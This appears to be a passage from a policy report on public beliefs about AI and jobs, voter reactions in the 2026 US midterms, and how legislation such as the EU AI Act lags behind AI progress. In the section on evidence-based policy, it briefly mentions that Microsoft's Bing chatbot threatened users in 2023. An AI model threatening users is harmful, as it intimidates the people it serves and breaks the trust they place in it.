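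Americans expected AI to take other people's jobs even before ChatGPT. The Verge's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence will destroy other people’s jobs, not theirs* reported a 2018 Gallup survey in which 73% of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 23% worried about being affected themselves. Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) reports a Pew survey from a year earlier than Gallup's, in which 77% expected robots to replace fast-food workers, 53% software engineers, 36% teachers and 20% nurses. In the same survey, 30% expected robots to replace them in their own jobs, so Americans rated themselves about as safe as teachers and nurses.

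### When a gap is not a bias

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, and all of them correctly expect it to lose 100 jobs within five years. If a pollster asks whether the industry will shrink, everyone says yes. If the pollster asks whether they expect to lose their own job, everyone says no, because each sees only a 10% chance. The gap between the two answers is 100 points. If the workers knew which 100 jobs would go, 10% would say yes to the second question, and the gap would be 90 points. Nobody is mistaken in either case. The 60% and 10% that Bracha and colleagues found could also come from workers with accurate expectations.

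A fair test needs numbers instead of yes or no. Let p be the probability that a worker gives to losing their own job, and s the share of all jobs that the same worker expects to go. For n workers who make up the whole workforce, the two averages should match:

(p1 + p2 + … + pn) / n = (s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n

Workers' individual chances of losing their jobs add up to the expected number of losses. If an industry's 1,000 workers put their own risk at 5% on average but expect 10% of the industry's jobs to go, they are forecasting 50 losses in one estimate and 100 in the other. Any one worker may be safer than average, but the group can't be, because it includes everyone in the industry.

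Both numbers must also cover the same period and the same kind of loss. If 100 of the 1,000 workers retire and the employer replaces none of them, a tenth of the jobs disappear without any layoffs. A mismatch between the averages would show that the beliefs are inconsistent, but only later events could show whether workers underestimated their own risk or overestimated everyone else's.

None of the surveys above asked the same workers for both numbers. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang that comes close, but it concerned when jobs would be lost rather than how many.

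In March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked all their respondents for the probability that they would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". The average was 20%. That would show optimism about their own jobs only if the same workers expected AI to eliminate more than a fifth of American jobs by early 2028. The available figures for overall employment come from different people. In a survey covering the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, employees expected AI to *raise* employment by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected a fall of 0.7%, according to longform.social. The comparison is rough because new jobs can offset losses in overall employment but don't reduce a worker's own risk of losing a job. Still, it gives no sign that workers expect losses everywhere except in their own job.

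Workers' estimates also vary widely around the 20% average. Among those who don't use AI at work, 53% put their chance of losing their job below 5%, as did 40% of those who do use it. Only 10% of users put it above 50%. The 20% average is compatible with the 6% who told Ipsos that AI will replace their job, because most people who see some risk don't think the loss is likely. The average may also be inflated, since some people answer 50% to mean they don't know.

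So far, the workers who answered below 5% look closer to the truth. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, although their data end in 2025 and the two years aren't over.

People seem to exaggerate how many others have already lost jobs to robots. The blogger Adi Gaskell describes a survey in which about 2,000 workers estimated the share of employees this had happened to. They guessed 29% on average, but only about 14% had lost a job that way themselves. Optimism about the future can't explain the gap, because the workers were reporting their own past losses. An earlier German survey found that employees weren't very optimistic about their own jobs. *Debating the Future of Work* reports that 13% thought a machine was likely to replace them, while researchers had put the country's risk of automation at 12%.

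### What could produce the gap

Neil Weinstein named unrealistic optimism in 1980. He asked American students how their chances of various events compared with those of their classmates, and on average they thought bad events, such as being fired, were less likely to happen to them. This showed a bias in the group as a whole, because accurate differences from the class average would cancel out across the class. Quartz applies the idea to a survey in which 65% of respondents said their own job was safe from automation but workers in other industries should worry. Unlike Weinstein's result, that figure doesn't show a bias, since 65% of workers could well have safer jobs than the rest.

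Polish research comes closer to Weinstein's method. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that people in Poland thought AI's harms were less likely to affect themselves and those close to them than others, and that the perceived risk rose with social distance. Some of this is probably unrealistic optimism, but the reversal in Denmark and India means that optimism can't be the full explanation. Udemy suggests that individualistic cultures encourage people to feel immune, while Indians see threats to the group as threats to themselves. That doesn't explain the Danish result. Jacobs' comparison also covers politics and the national economy, and his Indian respondents were mostly graduates in white-collar jobs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of culture.

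Workers may also know things about their own jobs that the polls don't measure. Most people can list the parts of their own job that a machine would struggle with, but they think of a stranger's job as its most obvious task. In edX's *The AI hesitation gap*, employed Americans estimated that AI could do a median of 20% of their job and guessed that their employers would say 30%. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers ranked four tax and auditing occupations by how much of the work a machine could do, and their order closely matched that of official labour-market researchers, so people can evidently judge jobs in their own field quite well.

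Workers who know their jobs well may still not know what AI can do. Maria, the payroll clerk, knows every exception in her company's overtime rules, but she judges AI by a chatbot she tried two years ago. Hartley and colleagues found that office and administrative staff use AI less than the nature of their work would predict, so they have fewer chances to learn what it can do. Workers who use it tend to become more worried. Even among people in similar occupations, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher. Familiarity with AI therefore doesn't seem to explain why workers feel safe.

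Bracha and colleagues found that workers who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive were more likely to fear losing their jobs than those who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and industry, the chance of fearing job loss was 21.2% among neutral workers, 6.1% among those who strongly agreed and 6.4% among those who strongly disagreed. Those who strongly disagreed had given AI none of their tasks, while neutral workers had often handed some over without gaining much.

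Differences in time span explain another part of the gap. If AI has a 1% chance of eliminating any given job each year, the risk is 2% over two years and 18% over 20. A 55-year-old can expect there to be fewer jobs in 20 years and still feel safe, because she'll have retired. But longer time spans don't always make workers more pessimistic about their own jobs. *Debating the Future of Work* describes a 2015 Pew survey in which 80% of US workers expected their own job to survive the next 50 years, while 65% believed machines would replace a large proportion of human labour. If "a large proportion" means half, and everyone else expected no replacement, the average expected loss was about 33%, well above the 20% who didn't expect their own job to last. If it means a quarter, the average was about 16%, and the two answers are consistent.

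News coverage probably raises workers' estimates of other people's job losses. Everyone who follows the news hears about a layoff of 10,000 people, but it affects roughly one American worker in 16,000. The poll Reuters reported followed a wave of AI-related job cuts at major companies, but Young and Mendez point out in *What workers are saying about AI* that such losses are a small share of the workforce. Someone relying on headlines alone could make Maria's mistake of believing that AI has taken a third of American jobs. Personal experience matters too. In Gaskell's account, workers who had lost a job to robots guessed that nearly half of all employees had.

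Together, the surveys provide stronger evidence that people exaggerate job losses so far than that they underestimate the risk to their own jobs. Over 10 or 20 years, however, people could turn out to have underestimated that risk, particularly if they underestimate how fast AI is improving.

### Who feels safest

Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by looking at its tasks. Hartley and colleagues use a score, developed by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, that counts the tasks a language model could help a person do in half the time or less without loss of quality. Exposure isn't a forecast of job loss, because a clerk who works twice as fast may either lose her job or be given twice as much work.

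Workers are roughly right about which jobs are more exposed. Those in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought replacement at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. But on the stricter Ipsos question, white-collar workers were barely more likely to expect replacement than workers overall (7% compared with 6%).

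Graduates used to feel safer than other workers. In the 2018 Gallup survey, 15% of them worried about AI taking their job, compared with 28% of people with less education. Bracha and colleagues found that by December 2025, holders of doctorates and professional degrees were the most likely to fear job loss, lower pay or some other bad outcome. The share of doctorate holders who feared for their job rose from zero to 14% in a year. Language models do much more desk work than earlier machines did, which would explain the change. Graduates are also more hopeful. Nearly half expect AI to improve their job, compared with about a fifth of workers with no more than a high-school education, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact*.

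Some groups' confidence is harder to justify. Only 2% of workers in educational services told Bracha and colleagues that they feared for their jobs, although Hartley and colleagues list education among the industries that use AI most. In leisure services, 21% of workers feared for their jobs, although personal-service occupations have low exposure scores. An industry contains many occupations, so a worried hotel employee may be a bookkeeper, but the mismatch between workers' fears and their industry's exposure is large.

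Surveys give conflicting results by race. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) found Black and Hispanic workers in the US far more optimistic than others about automation's effect on their jobs. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers in the 2026 Ipsos survey expected AI to replace them. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the first was about automation in general, and the Ipsos survey of about 1,300 workers included too few Black workers for a precise figure.

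### How feeling safe affects preparation

A worker who wrongly feels safe has less reason to save or retrain. Suppose losing a job costs someone six months' pay. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is about two and a half days' pay, which hardly justifies an evening course. At 20%, it is more than a month's pay. Exaggerated fear could also lead a family to cut its spending needlessly, since earlier studies cited by Hartley and colleagues found that workers change their spending when they expect a layoff.

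Direct evidence that workers who feel safe from AI train less is weak. Digital Watch reports that 55% of British workers in the Udemy survey had received no AI training, which Udemy blames on a gap between awareness and action. But Udemy profits from selling courses, and the figure doesn't compare workers who felt safe with those who didn't. Some of the untrained workers may have had no time to study or no employer willing to pay.

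Confidence also affects bargaining over pay. Bracha and colleagues estimate that 14% of workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had become more likely to ask for a raise, compared with 3.1% of those who were neutral. None of these surveys measured what workers want from a union. But a union bargains for everyone, so a member who expects one in ten jobs to be lost has good reason to support a severance agreement, even if she thinks she will keep her own.

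Voters can also support compulsory public insurance against losing a job to AI because they expect other people to need it. If the insurance were voluntary, people who felt safe would stay out. The insurer would be left with the customers most at risk and would have to raise its price, which would drive more of them away. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem because people who feel safe can't opt out.

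Fear for one's own job may still strengthen support for regulation. In a 2017 survey, 89% of people who were certain they would lose their job to AI within five years wanted AI "definitely" regulated (Route Fifty, 2017). But this group was small, since 91% of all respondents saw no risk to their job. People who already distrust AI may also be more likely both to expect to lose their job and to want regulation.

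## Whether new beliefs about AI change what voters demand

The argument that underestimation leaves a democracy unprepared assumes that if people expected AI to advance faster, they would demand that their government prepare for it. For that to happen, people have to hear that AI is advancing faster than they thought, believe it, worry about the consequences, and want a particular measure in response. They also have to care enough about the measure for it to affect their vote. Researchers have tested most of these steps in survey experiments, and the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide some evidence about voting.

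Polls about AI often don't separate concern, salience and demand. Concern is worry about what AI will do. Salience is how highly a person ranks AI among all issues. Demand is support for a specific measure, such as a retraining fund. Maria, the payroll clerk, can be very worried about AI, choose a candidate because of her rent, and have no opinion on retraining.

### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

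Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the premise most directly. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival date for this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group saw no date. All respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs. They also reported how confident they were in those estimates, how much they worried about losing work, and how they rated several policies, including retraining, limits on automation, and universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen.

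Reading a forecast with an earlier date generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of any of these policies, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but their policy preferences were the same.

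Summaries of the experiment disagree about which date raised worry. UC Merced's news article first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and later that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The abstract contradicts the first statement and is consistent with the second. But this doesn't mean that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because all three forecasts may have raised worry by about the same small amount, with only the 2060 result large enough to count as significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) between two of them. Combining the three forecast groups reduces that margin to about 0.09.

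Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than a date two years away. They didn't test this, but it would explain why the forecasts hardly changed people's own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Those who dismissed the 2026 forecast were right, since AI hasn't replaced teachers, nurses or most other workers on the list.

If people didn't believe the forecasts, the experiment says little about what they would demand if they did. Suppose a message brings the date a person expects forward by a years, and each year raises support for retraining by b percentage points. The survey then records a change of

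a × b

Suppose support rises by one point for each year that a message moves people's expectations. A message that moves them by only six months would then raise support by half a point. With 610 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is more than 5 points, so the survey couldn't detect that change. It probably would detect the 10-point rise from a message that moved expectations by ten years. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that a short text with an expert forecast won't create demand for preparation, but much weaker evidence about people who have really come to expect rapid change.

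Zhang's earlier work suggests that changing beliefs may not be enough either. In three experiments on workplace automation, she found that raising awareness of it didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Golin and Rauh review that work in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023). They say that workers did update their beliefs about automation, but consider the results on policy inconclusive.

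Menon and Zhang also surveyed each person only once, just after the person read the text, so they couldn't see how opinions change over months of news or after a colleague loses a job.

### Telling workers about their own risk

Golin and Rauh did change what people wanted from government, by telling workers about their own occupation. They asked 4,284 Americans who were working or looking for work how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then gave randomly chosen participants the average answer from workers in the same occupation in a May 2020 survey, and compared it with the participant's own answer. This figure measured other workers' fears, but some participants read that it came from economists at Oxford. Others read that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs.

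When the figure was 50 to 100 percentage points higher than a worker's own estimate, the worker's preferred average income tax rate rose by 4 percentage points. The basic income they wanted more than doubled (a rise of 77 log points, or a factor of about 2.2). Workers given bad news also became more supportive of government-funded retraining and more likely to say they would join a union, while those given good news became less supportive of retraining. Workers' views on redistribution moved slightly more when the figure was labelled as coming from people like them than from experts.

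These effects apply to an extreme case. Even in the most worried broad occupations, such as food preparation and transport, the average worker put the risk at just under half. So a gap of 50 points or more probably occurred only among workers who had felt almost completely safe in an occupation where others were very afraid. The experimental effect is also much smaller than a simple comparison of workers in the control group would suggest. Those with no fear of automation favoured an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their job favoured a rate of about a third. Some of that 18-point difference must come from other differences between fearful and confident workers, although the experimental effect may also be smaller because participants believed only part of what they read.

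Bad news about automation didn't make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, but it did make them less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. Good news made them more likely to say they would vote. If people who come to fear automation want more from government but vote less, politicians have less reason to provide it.

### Telling people that robots haven't reduced employment

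In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tried to reduce fear of losing jobs to technology. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the US and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to lower unemployment. One randomly chosen group read that technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, and that a study of robots in several countries had found no net effect on employment. Another group read that robots reduce low-skilled workers' share of employment.

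The message about total employment reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone at the middle of the control group to about the 44th percentile. The effect was somewhat stronger in the US, and people showed no sign of returning to their earlier views in a follow-up survey. The message about low-skilled workers changed little, presumably because about 90% of people already expected automation to have unequal effects.

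The message reduced concern about unemployment mainly among people who had been pessimistic about technology, but their views on policy stayed the same. Optimists became less supportive of government intervention, while people with neutral views became somewhat more supportive. Arntz and colleagues conclude that information campaigns are unlikely to shift policy demand in a clear direction.

| Experiment | Message | Change in policy demand |
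|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | AI will replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | None found |
| Golin and Rauh | Risk of job loss in the worker's own occupation | Preferred tax up 4 points and preferred basic income more than doubled, if the risk was 50–100 points above the worker's estimate |
| Arntz and colleagues | Robots have not reduced total employment | Less among optimists, somewhat more among neutral people, none among pessimists |

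The results most likely differ because Golin and Rauh gave workers information specific to them. Many people expect AI to take other people's jobs but not theirs, so a forecast about the whole economy may not change what they expect for themselves. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk, but changed neither their policy preferences nor their view of the risk to their own occupation.

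People's existing beliefs also matter. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so Menon and Zhang's message contained little that was new to them except the date. The finding that robots hadn't reduced employment contradicted what most people believed, so it had more potential to change their minds. That would explain why Arntz and colleagues could lower concern with a short text, but not why Golin and Rauh changed policy preferences by raising fear. Personal risk seems to matter more than whether a message raises or lowers concern.

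This makes the hidden premise doubtful as it stands. Someone who learns that AI's time horizon doubles every four months may not work out what that means for a payroll clerk. A government could give each worker an estimate for their occupation, but the estimate would not be reliable. Golin and Rauh call automation risk extremely difficult to predict, and they used other workers' fears because they wanted to shift beliefs, not to defend a forecast.

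### Votes on data centres

The midterms were a much less controlled test, but people cast real votes. The clearest result was opposition to data centres, buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their systems. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction, as Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of data centres and other developments.

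The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the measures ranged from bans to limits on energy use and nonbinding votes. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, so the result is less national than it may appear. Counts also vary. One tracker listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen uncounted, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

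Places that vote on restricting data centres are probably places where many people already oppose them. That makes the 27 approvals less surprising, but it explains the 13 rejections less well, since those measures would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on these measures. People plainly opposed data centres near their homes, but this doesn't show that AI decided the elections for Congress.

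### Did voters turn against AI or against Republicans?

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and several prominent winners had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Democrats who ran partly on a moratorium on data-centre construction, including Gina Hinojosa in Texas, won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party hadn't held for decades. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute said the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win.

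Polls appear to support or refute this reading, depending on the question. The table combines an NBC exit poll with an October poll by the New York Times and Siena. Nazzaro and Frazin report the exit poll in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, as does NDTV Profit, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the October poll.

| Question | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI harm society more than it helps? | Concern | Two-thirds said yes |
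| Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | Opposition to a specific project | 76% |
| Were data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in your vote for Congress? | Importance, without ranking | 56% |
| Are AI and data centres the most important issue in your vote for Congress? | Salience | Less than 1% |

These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes too far in saying that a majority of voters called data centres "a top issue". When pollsters asked voters to rank issues, AI ranked low. Gallup found AI and data centres tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

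How much AI affected the result depends on how many people it caused to vote differently, which none of these polls shows. Suppose 1% of voters decide based on AI and choose Democrats by 80% to 20%, when they would otherwise have split evenly. The Democrats' margin would grow by only 0.6 points. But in the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial". If one in ten of them switched their vote from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin would grow by 4.6 points, enough to decide many close races.

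Most of the indirect evidence points to a general swing against Republicans. Voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres among their concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. The comparison is imperfect because Hinojosa told voters that Abbott's pause on permits existed "in name only", so some may not have believed he had changed.

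Voters who considered AI and data centres important leaned towards Democrats in several key races. But Democratic voters may have considered the issue important because their candidates kept talking about it, in which case it didn't win the party those votes. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. However, the poll was publicised by Climate Power, a campaign group that wants politicians to take up the issue, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show how many votes it moved.

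### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political funds spent heavily on AI policy. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, supports stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors lighter federal rules that override state laws. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

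| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, according to NDTV Profit | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean voters preferred its policies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Some of the winners it backed also disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose.

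Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive general-election race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss is weak evidence of a vote against AI, because most Republicans supported by either network in the other close races also lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than those supported by Leading the Future, though there were too few such races to be sure.

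The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so even this race didn't give voters a clear choice between regulating AI and leaving it alone.

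### What voters were reacting to

Voters' opposition to data centres in the midterms doesn't show that new beliefs about AI change what voters demand. They had more immediate reasons, which didn't depend on how capable they expected AI to become. They complained about electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Lori Lodes, the president of Climate Power, said data centres had become a way of talking about the cost of living. A series of AI-enabled hacks during the year had also added to people's unease.

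Some opposition to data centres came from people who saw little use for more AI. Buchanan described focus groups in which participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When they learned that such buildings support services like satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well and asked why more data centres were needed. Someone who underestimates AI, as Maria does, could easily agree, since she would see no reason to accept higher power bills for a chatbot she considers useless.

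Forecasts did matter to some voters. Younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, that they feared going into debt and spending years training for jobs that AI would then eliminate. Persily argued that AI executives' public warnings about job losses had made people more anxious. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, referred in his victory speech to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed a local data centre, so opposition wasn't only about water and electricity. But the exit polls don't appear to have included a question about how fast people thought AI was improving.

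Before the election, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that immediate harms mobilise people better than distant ones. In tests of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while the risk of human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings, and rose only after news stories in August 2025 about suicides linked to AI. The study comes from people who want to mobilise the public, and it measured reactions to messages rather than votes, but its conclusion fits the midterms well, because data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see.

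Trippenbach and colleagues also explain that when an issue has low salience, politicians and interest groups influence policy more than public opinion does, even if most people want regulation. Data centres were more salient where they were on the ballot, but worry about jobs hasn't produced a similar campaign for retraining or insurance.

One reason may be that people dislike the proposed remedies. Basic income is a common proposal for mass unemployment, but TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) suggests, based on a global survey, that many people would rather have work than payments. Someone with that preference could expect AI to advance very quickly and still give Menon and Zhang the same answer on basic income as someone who expects nothing to change.

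Politicians also have few alternatives to offer. At a Newsweek event after the election, a moderator asked Mamo how policymakers could respond to workers' fears. Mamo said they didn't yet have a robust set of answers. He mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a layoff. Maria can vote against a data centre if her town holds a vote on one, but she can't vote for protections for payroll clerks until a candidate proposes some.

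## How underestimation leaves legislatures late

Even if a candidate proposes protections for payroll clerks, wins, and keeps the promise, Maria would wait years for them. Legislators have to draft and pass a bill, an agency has to hire people who can apply it, and employers usually get time to comply before the agency can fine them. Legislators may start too late if they think AI is improving slowly, and even those who understand AI well can be late because opponents can delay a bill at every step.

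### Two causes of lateness

It takes time to draft and pass a law, set up an agency and prepare to enforce the rules. This work starts only when legislators decide to act, so any years in which they haven't noticed the problem add to the delay.

Let e be the number of years by which a change comes sooner than legislators expect, and x the number of years by which their law takes longer than they planned. If they start as late as they think they safely can, the law takes effect

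e + x

years after the change. Suppose AI replaces most payroll clerks in 2030, but legislators expect this in 2034. They think a law takes three years, so they start in 2031. It actually takes seven, and the law takes effect in 2038, eight years late. Four of those years come from underestimating AI and four from underestimating how long the law would take.

Underestimating AI lengthens the time before anyone writes a bill, while lobbying, vetoes and staff shortages lengthen the time afterwards. One can therefore learn why a legislature was late by checking in which period it lost time. The two causes can reinforce each other, because a lobbyist who asks for another year of study will more easily persuade someone who thinks there are ten years left.

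### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses, banning some uses and imposing duties on "high-risk" ones. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which are hard to classify this way because they have no single use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on these models before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The table draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

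| Date | What takes effect | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans, for example on social scoring | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers | 64 |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 80 |
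| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 88 |

In 40 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 50-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 1,000-fold. The slower rate fits 2021 to 2024 better, since the estimates of about four months cover only more recent years. A law proposed today and passed on the EU's 40-month schedule would enter into force in spring 2030. If growth continues at a rate between these two, AI systems would by then have time horizons 50 to 1,000 times as long as today's.

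The comparison shows that legislators can't write rules only for the AI that exists when they start drafting. But it leaves out that many rules don't depend on what AI can do. An employer who screens job applicants with AI has the same duties whether the software dates from 2021 or 2027. Many harms also appear only once AI is widely used, which gives legislators more time. Legislators can also revise a bill, as they did when they added the chapter on general-purpose models.

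Experts disagree about how well the Act will last. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists in European AI policy over several rounds on whether the Act's risk-based approach would be future-proof as general-purpose models improve. About 34% thought this likely, 24% thought it unlikely, and 43% chose the midpoint. One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", because regulation sets out the values that new technologies have to meet.

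The EU AI Act's first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by 16 months. This amending law entered into force six days before the duties were due. The delay came mainly from slow preparation and had little to do with underestimating AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that would show companies how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Many national governments were also slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that enforcement can begin only when those authorities exist.

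The postponement will have effects beyond 2027. If a private company puts a recruitment tool on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, has a different objection. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the rules without fixing this. If she is right, enforcing the original rules on schedule would have been worse than enforcing them late.

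### Acting before the evidence is in

Legislators who want to act early face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer while it is new, but nobody knows yet what its effects will be. By the time people know them, firms have built their work around the technology and changing it is expensive. For example, requiring a person to check every payslip would cost little today, but a great deal once employers had laid off most of their payroll clerks. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are cheap to correct.

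The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's version, governments at least learn more by waiting, whereas what researchers learn about one generation of AI models may be out of date before a legislature can use it.

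Rules based on computing power show how legislatures fall behind. Some laws impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may make the training threshold a worse guide to risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, still covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

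Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong proof before acting has often served industries that wanted delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to "justify drastic action". Casper et al. find similar language in a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks.

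They also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Effects on society are harder to measure than test scores. A good safety record can also mislead, as when nine successful flights of the space shuttle Challenger led engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

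The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. There is much less evidence for some of the most serious AI risks. The tobacco history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but it doesn't show that legislators should act on almost no evidence. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the warnings turned out to be right.

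Critics of early AI legislation argue that weak evidence produces bad rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from AGI because there is no past data to check the estimates against. A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asks for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal".

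Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them report accidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to require accident reports, which would supply evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the US federal government only one, a government institute for AI safety.

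Critics say that these measures would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if legislators found the new information persuasive. The first answer is weaker for small companies, and neither answer helps if the government has nobody who can interpret the reports.

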